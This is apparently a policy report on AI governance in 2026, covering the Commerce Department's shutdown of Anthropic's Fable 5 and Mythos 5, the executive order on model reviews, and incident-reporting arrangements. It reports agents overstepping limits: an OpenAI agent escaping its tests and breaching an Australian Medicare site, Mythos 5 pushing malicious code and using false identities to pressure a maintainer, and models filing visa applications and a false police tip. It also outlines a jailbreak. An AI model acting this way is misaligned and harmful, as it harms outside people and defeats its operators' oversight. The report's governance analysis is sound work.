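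Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, could not find out why. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Officials had dismissed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after a few days, and some told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over at the end of April, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

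On the morning of 6 May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on television that officials were studying an executive order under which companies would release risky models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bars a new medicine from sale until its maker has shown that it is safe and works, so the comparison implied that AI models would need a licence. That night the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, backed away from the idea, writing that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She wanted innovators, "not bureaucracy", to lead safe deployment. One lobbyist told Politico that factions in the White House disagreed about what should happen, according to Raw Story's *Top White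 House official forced to clean up mess*.

A milder order was ready two weeks later. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about an hour before it was due to take place, saying the order might slow innovation, according to Tech Policy Press. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who had lobbied against it.

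### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the signing ceremony for an earlier draft and 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

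Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the reviews should work:

1. Within 60 days, agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's hacking skill, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches that level.
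3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends when a company first releases a model to partners, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. A company that planned to give banks a model on 1 September could give government testers access from 2 August, and the public might not see the model until much later.

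The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Because the test is secret, developers cannot train their models to pass it, but they also cannot tell in advance whether a model will qualify. Trump's order required companies to ask the NSA, whereas under Biden's order they could calculate before training whether they would cross the computing threshold.

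The scheme relied on companies to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provided no new money.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Sacks, who had opposed the draft, praised the signed order and cited this passage to counter fears of an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). However, the disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

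### Friday 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Dawn reported that a person close to Anthropic had told Reuters the government had approved the release.

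Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Washington time. The letter barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The ban took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would last "until further notice", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

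Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not affect. Its older models stayed available. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because an address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship. Anthropic could not have used addresses to distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague at the next desk.

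Both models were off before midnight, and Fortune (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., so the whole sequence ended at most about seven hours after the letter arrived. By Saturday afternoon a US official had confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Less is known about the hours before 5:21 p.m. Reuters' source said only that the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, and the company said the evidence it had received was verbal. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter in which two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked when officials first raised their concern, and whether they had invited Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. Without those answers, outsiders cannot calculate how long officials took to act after learning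 of the flaw. The order came three days after the release of Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | −3 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic disables both models | 0 |
| 14 June | More than 80 security specialists ask for the restrictions to end | 2 |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff negotiate at the Commerce Department | 3 |
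| 18 June | Four House members send Commerce 12 questions | 6 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for some American organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 |

### An old power with a new reach

Export controls restrict what leaves the country and, through a rule on "deemed exports", what foreigners inside it may receive. An is-informed letter is a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, frequently before issuing a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the June 2026 order was a familiar kind of letter, but its breadth was unprecedented.

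Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before.

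Three parts of the legal reasoning were new:

- **The model as a controlled technology.** An earlier Biden rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights. Commerce now appeared to control the model itself. The act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something, but the letter did not identify what Fable 5 was necessary for.
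- **Use as an export.** Anthropic's customers send requests to its computers and receive answers, and the weights never leave. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote access to software as falling outside export controls, provided no code or technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the existing law fell short.
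- **A worldwide ban.** The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Commerce used it to bar a nurse in Norway.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skill gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The order's legal weakness was that it went beyond that worry and applied the ban to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

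No other department had to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in Commerce's decisions on licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

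Kessler's answer holds for an ordinary letter about one shipment of chips. It is less convincing here, because the House members had asked about a separate requirement in the 2018 act that Commerce work with other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. Officials may not have time for such a review when they fear an imminent attack, but an agency could still impose a control for a few days and ask other departments to review it while it is in force.

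Two months after Mythos, the government still had not settled who was in charge, and other officials became involved despite the lack of a formal review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and held regular calls with Anthropic, while Fall's staff at CAISI held technical meetings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been Amazon's contact when that company raised its concerns, even though his department does not run AI testing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the talks but thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

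### How serious the flaw was

The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the warning to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

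Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic described it as essentially asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models. If that is right, a hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work that evening with another model.

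The comparison is good evidence that the order was disproportionate, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. It also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A trick that exposes simple bugs in one program might expose worse ones in another, and the weaker models might not find those. More than 80 security executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, took Anthropic's side. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, also called the government's actions an overreaction, according to PYMNTS.

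Officials can fairly reply that they had to act before anyone had finished these comparisons. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and a safeguard had failed within days of launch. If the same method had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability, waiting two weeks could have been disastrous, whereas officials could reverse a shutdown. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly opposed to the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

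The case for precaution is weaker because the jailbreak was expected. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would find narrow ways round the safeguards, and the government had spent weeks testing them. Officials had time to decide how bad a jailbreak would have to be to justify withdrawing the model. They could also have asked Anthropic to block the technique first, or at least told it in writing what the technique was.

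Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly disliked the company. The best evidence for this suspicion is that Commerce did not restrict other companies' models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. The House members asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard.

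Much of the other evidence suggests the order was not a planned punishment. The warning came from one of Anthropic's partners, through Bessent, whom Axios' sources considered more reasonable about the company than Hegseth. Lutnick negotiated throughout and lifted the controls within three weeks. Two weeks after the order, the administration also held back OpenAI's new model, though OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. The feud may have made officials less willing to call Anthropic before acting, but the public evidence fits a hurried overreaction better. Commerce kept its technical evidence private, so a classified finding could still change that judgement.

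### The terms for switching the models back on

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", and he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use the model (Fortune, 2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. This order makes sense because the government could vet a few organisations but not the whole public.

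On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. According to Bove (2026), he wrote publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

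Anthropic described its commitments more specifically. It said it would give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests. It would also warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. The settlement therefore covered future products, although the controls had begun with a flaw in just one.

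The most direct security gain was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. According to Anthropic, it stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests from people writing and debugging software. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why Commerce needed to remove the model before Anthropic could improve them.

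Neither side has pointed to an attack that the shutdown prevented. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, and attackers could still use other models during the 18 days. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. The promised access and faster warnings may be useful, but Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this without an order.

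The episode did expose a missing standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks, based on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question and probably on the second. It might score high on the third because the prompt was simple. If officials had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have debated these scores on 12 June instead of whether the flaw was "minor".

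### Allies lose access

The immediate damage from the order was mostly political. The order applied to Britain and Japan just as it did to China and Russia. It interrupted the EU cyber agency's negotiations for access and left Japan's financial services minister waiting for an explanation. Few foreign organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for only three days, and some early Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

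Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order baffling, because the same administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China while cutting off close allies from a tool for repairing their software.

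A presidential memorandum of 5 June instructed American security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the agencies relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. One week later, the Commerce Department's order showed allied governments that they faced the same risk. Lutnick discussed wider access with allies at the G7 summit in France, but on 30 June Anthropic was still seeking permission to give Mythos 5 to its international partners.

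### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Officials asked it to limit the release but issued no order, and OpenAI instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users it was bad news. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

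OpenAI could in theory have refused, but Anthropic's best models had been offline for two weeks. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain. Asked how the government could get the next company to volunteer, he told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order.

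Critics on the left and right concluded that the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes this argument from the right. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that officials could use this informal power to favour friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model.

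The administration's defence rests on the wording of its executive order, which does support it. The reviews are voluntary, and the June controls came from a different law. In practice, though, Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, and OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. "De facto licensing" was a fair description of what these two companies faced that summer, but two cases do not prove that every new frontier model needed permission.

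A proper licensing law would give a company published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic had none of these while they waited. Congress would have to pass such a law, and a separate Just Security analysis of the word "voluntary" in the order argues that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme without a statute. If a company accepts a government request instead, the matter may never reach a court.

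### A framework that nobody outside could read

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, and they nearly met the deadline. On 4 August officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few others, and told them the government would not publish it. The officials also planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

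Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, since a developer or a foreign intelligence service could learn from them. But officials could publish who makes a decision and how long it takes without revealing the test questions. The executive order calls for a classified benchmark but does not say that the framework around it should be secret.

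Secrecy also favours the companies that were briefed. Other firms may decline to volunteer because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), developers of open models were largely left out, although they may need the rules most, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump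 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Three months after officials finished the framework, a start-up with a capable new model still could not look up what the government expected of it.

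## Agents acting without permission and the US task force of October 2026

The secret review framework dealt with models that companies were preparing to release. In the summer of 2026, some agents that companies and official testers were still running internally broke into outside computers or contacted strangers without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Because a review before release could not have warned them about these incidents, officials depended on whoever ran the agent to notice what it had done and tell the right office.

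In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months after they happened. In some cases, independent researchers had found them first.

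### An email to a tip-off inbox

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was supposed to be researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

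Unusually, outsiders can date almost every step. In November a minister gave parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
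| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. The 7-1-7 target allows eight days for detection and notification together, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The slow detection is easier to excuse than the slow reporting. OpenAI's security team found the breach while looking back through what the company described as billions of test and training runs, and a research task about medical spending would not have been an obvious place to start. But the team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about a month before the company reported it.

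OpenAI then used a slow channel, an email address where the public can report security flaws. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff found it about 35 hours later, during their daily inbox check on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. That pace is reasonable for a message from a stranger, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had broken into a government system. A phone call to Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator could have alerted the government the same day.

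Instead, the coordinator, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident about nine days after the email. Unlike the cases that worried Grundy and Sadler, it fully met Australia's definition of a cyber incident, so a better list of hazards would not have got the news any sooner from one agency's security team to the people responsible for coordinating a national response.

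Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). At the time of the announcement, he believed the agent had not accessed any personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may also have affected three other government systems.

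The government set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a "rapid review". Ministers also gained a new argument for the AI safety law they hoped to introduce in 2027. The emails show that before the announcement, government staff also worried that OpenAI might publish the story first. The worry was practical as well as political, because publicity before the repairs were complete could have drawn other hackers to the same flaw.

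### An incident inside Britain's testing institute

AISI had its own incident on 28 July. That morning its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a test of models' hacking skills. Staff began checking within minutes, found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations, and stopped all the test runs within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

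AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved had prevented it.

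The testers had made this behaviour more likely. They had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as they often did to measure a model's full capabilities. They had also not told the agents which online actions were forbidden. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake.

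AISI told the authorities far sooner than OpenAI had. Out-Law News reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day. Before publishing anything, AISI told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, seven days after detecting it, according to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office.

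AISI had advantages that Services Australia lacked. It was running the agents, so it had full records of what they did and could switch them off without asking a company. As part of the British government, it also knew whom to call. Even so, nobody noticed the unauthorised activity for up to three days after it began on 25 July. The team spotted it through general network monitoring, because AISI had not built a system to watch these tests as they ran. It promised to build one, and planned an independent review by METR, the non-profit that had helped the British taskforce in 2023 under the name ARC Evals. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) said it had since done extensive work on security and monitoring.

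### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department about the applications on 8 October. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems.

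Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip, dated 18 July, about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police said the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified every federal, state and local government agency involved. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring would reliably catch unintended actions.

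Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. That seems right, since discarding a false form is easier than recovering a stolen file. But the police had reason to be annoyed, because a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic gave notice one to two weeks after discovering the cases, which was faster than OpenAI's month but much slower than AISI's few hours.

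Members of Congress had already struggled to find out when Anthropic first knew about its July incidents. In a letter of 10 August, they asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had seen anything unusual in the test environments before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, also published by Rep. Casar's office, they complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. They asked it again, along with whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, but they could not compel an answer by letter.

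### An accord and a task force

When Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House already had a new task force to receive the report. President Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He had decided in September to call AI "super intelligence". The week before the announcement, he had met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

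The task force's first job was to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and company leaders had signed in September. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but The Next Web's coverage suggests that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

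The companies promised to strengthen their internal security, have outsiders evaluate the safety of their models and give their boards oversight of frontier AI development. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. These promises resemble the voluntary commitments of 2023, which also covered outside testing and security. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is fair because it has no penalties and Congress did not pass it. As in 2023, the most likely legal remedy for a broken promise would be a deception case, which would be slow.

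Trump chose four officials to lead the task force:

- **Jay Clayton**, the director of national intelligence, is its chair. He also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- **Emil Michael**, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is a vice chair and is building the system through which companies will report incidents.
- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
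- **Scott Kupor** runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is not among them, although his department runs CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, and in June used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. The choice of Clayton may be a better guide to what companies can expect. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises an industry-run regulator for stockbrokers. Nguyen expects him to encourage AI companies to set up a similar body and to give that body mostly voluntary guidance.

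*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The members also decided to ask the president's science advisers for a study of the dangers, covering cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability", which seems to include agents that act without permission.

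Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It has four months to do so. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

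### A duty without a penalty

The task force acted before it had a charter. Its leaders issued a statement the same day Anthropic contacted it about the visa applications. They demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. They also expected Anthropic to tell the affected organisations and the public at once, and to help any Americans who had been harmed.

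Few improvised responses have come faster. It was also a change of tone for an administration that had just called its model reviews voluntary, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt to exert more power over AI companies. But Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The leaders also cited no law, only the task force itself and what they called a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, presumably the accord.

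The statement also left the duty vague. It did not define an incident, so a company whose agents attempt thousands of odd things a day would have to guess which ones to report, and might report too many or too few. "Immediately" is just as hard to interpret. If the period starts when an agent misbehaves, even a careful company will often report late, because it must first find the behaviour in its records. A company can avoid the duty by not looking very hard if the period starts only when staff discover the incident. A reporting rule should not discourage searches like OpenAI's retrospective review in August, which uncovered a breach that Services Australia had not noticed.

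Immediate publicity can also conflict with security. AISI told GitHub about its agents before it told the public, and Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations because their systems were still vulnerable. A better rule would require a company to notify the affected organisation and the government at once, then let them agree on when to publish.

The companies nonetheless have reasons to take the demand seriously. The Pentagon is a major customer for AI, the FTC can investigate firms for deceiving the public, and Commerce showed in June that it could remove a model from the market in an evening. None of these powers requires a company to report an incident, but a company that angers the task force cannot be sure that the agencies behind it won't use them against it. That may persuade the largest developers to cooperate, but it is less likely to influence a foreign company or a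 small start-up without government contracts.

### The autumn attacks as a first test

In the autumn the task force faced the different problem of people deliberately using AI agents to break into computers. It met on 12 November, 28 days after adopting its charter. The Express Tribune, citing an administration spokesperson, reports that Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents and share information about cyber threats. Members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

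Other agencies published most of what outsiders know about the attacks:

| Date in 2026 | Body | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 days of October | Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access, against fewer than 200 a month in spring |
| 24 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 5 December | FBI | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October |

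The Japanese figures, from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), amount to about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than seven in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports to the regulator don't cover the tools used. A single attack on a company that stores data for many others could also produce dozens of reports. The rise is too large to ignore, but these figures don't show how much of it AI caused.

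The British assessment is more useful for deciding what to do. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the centre found attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used familiar methods. The centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. British ministers had given businesses similar advice in April, after AISI's tests of Mythos. If organisations still fall victim to attacks that ordinary precautions would stop, another warning to company boards may achieve little.

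The FBI issued its warning at least five weeks after the campaigns began, based on the dates in Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). How quickly the bureau responded is unclear, because the date it learned of the campaigns is not public and it may have privately warned some of the targets earlier.

These attacks expose a gap in the reporting system Michael is building. According to Stan, the system is meant to have AI labs warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A company such as Anthropic can see misuse on its own computers, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign, and could report accounts that appear to have been resold. But when an attacker downloads an open model and runs it privately, the model's developer can't see how it is used. The victims or their security suppliers will usually notice first, so the November discussion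 about infrastructure operators was probably more relevant to the autumn attacks than the standards for AI developers.

The task force cannot give those operators legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which witnesses had urged Congress a year earlier to renew, already provides some protection, including for monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. It was still in force in November but due to expire in December, before the end of the 120 days. Renewing it was the most urgent legal step, but only Congress could do that, and the task force could only recommend it.

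### A coordinator that depends on other agencies

The strongest argument for the task force is that it makes clearer who is responsible, which was the weakest part of earlier responses. In December 2025 nobody could tell Congress which office had handled Anthropic's espionage report, and in June several departments were still competing over the company's models. A company that discovers a similar problem now at least has an obvious group to contact, chaired by an intelligence chief, with a Pentagon official responsible for the reporting system. Senior officials can also call each other without waiting for a new law, and on 9 October they agreed on a message within a day.

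Nguyen argues that the task force and the industry should also agree on procedures for reporting major national security and cyber incidents. He wants the proposed industry body to give allies, including AISI, a forum to comment on its standards. He warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves, and suggests that a national laboratory help decide what to measure.

His comparison with stockbrokers also shows that the arrangement lacks legal backing. American law requires most stockbrokers to join the industry's regulator, which can fine or expel them and whose rules need SEC approval, but an AI company can leave a voluntary body whenever it likes. Clayton's experience at the SEC would be more valuable if he had a similar law for AI companies, and the task force could use its remaining weeks to ask Congress for one.

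By the November meeting, the task force had produced a charter, one public demand and a request for a report, and its members were still discussing the standards that would specify what the demand required. That is not unreasonable for a body less than six weeks old. But a company that discovered an incident that week had no published definition, deadline or form to follow, more than a month after the leaders had said that reporting was compulsory.

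The planned channel would also send reports to Washington, although the agents' targets may be in any country. The October statement asked companies to inform the "entities involved", which could include foreign agencies, but it promised help only to "harmed Americans". If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach through such a channel in August, American officials would have known about it a month before they needed to tell anyone in Canberra. Unless the system requires the company or the task force to warn the affected agency, Services Australia could still learn of the next breach from its public inbox.

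## Standing arrangements built or proposed since April 2026

On 9 October, the White House task force demanded immediate incident reports without defining an incident. A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defined one kind, the "super intelligence control incident". Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in such an incident, an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and these actions compromise the limits or security measures its operator had set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, but it generally excludes cases where an attacker steered the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

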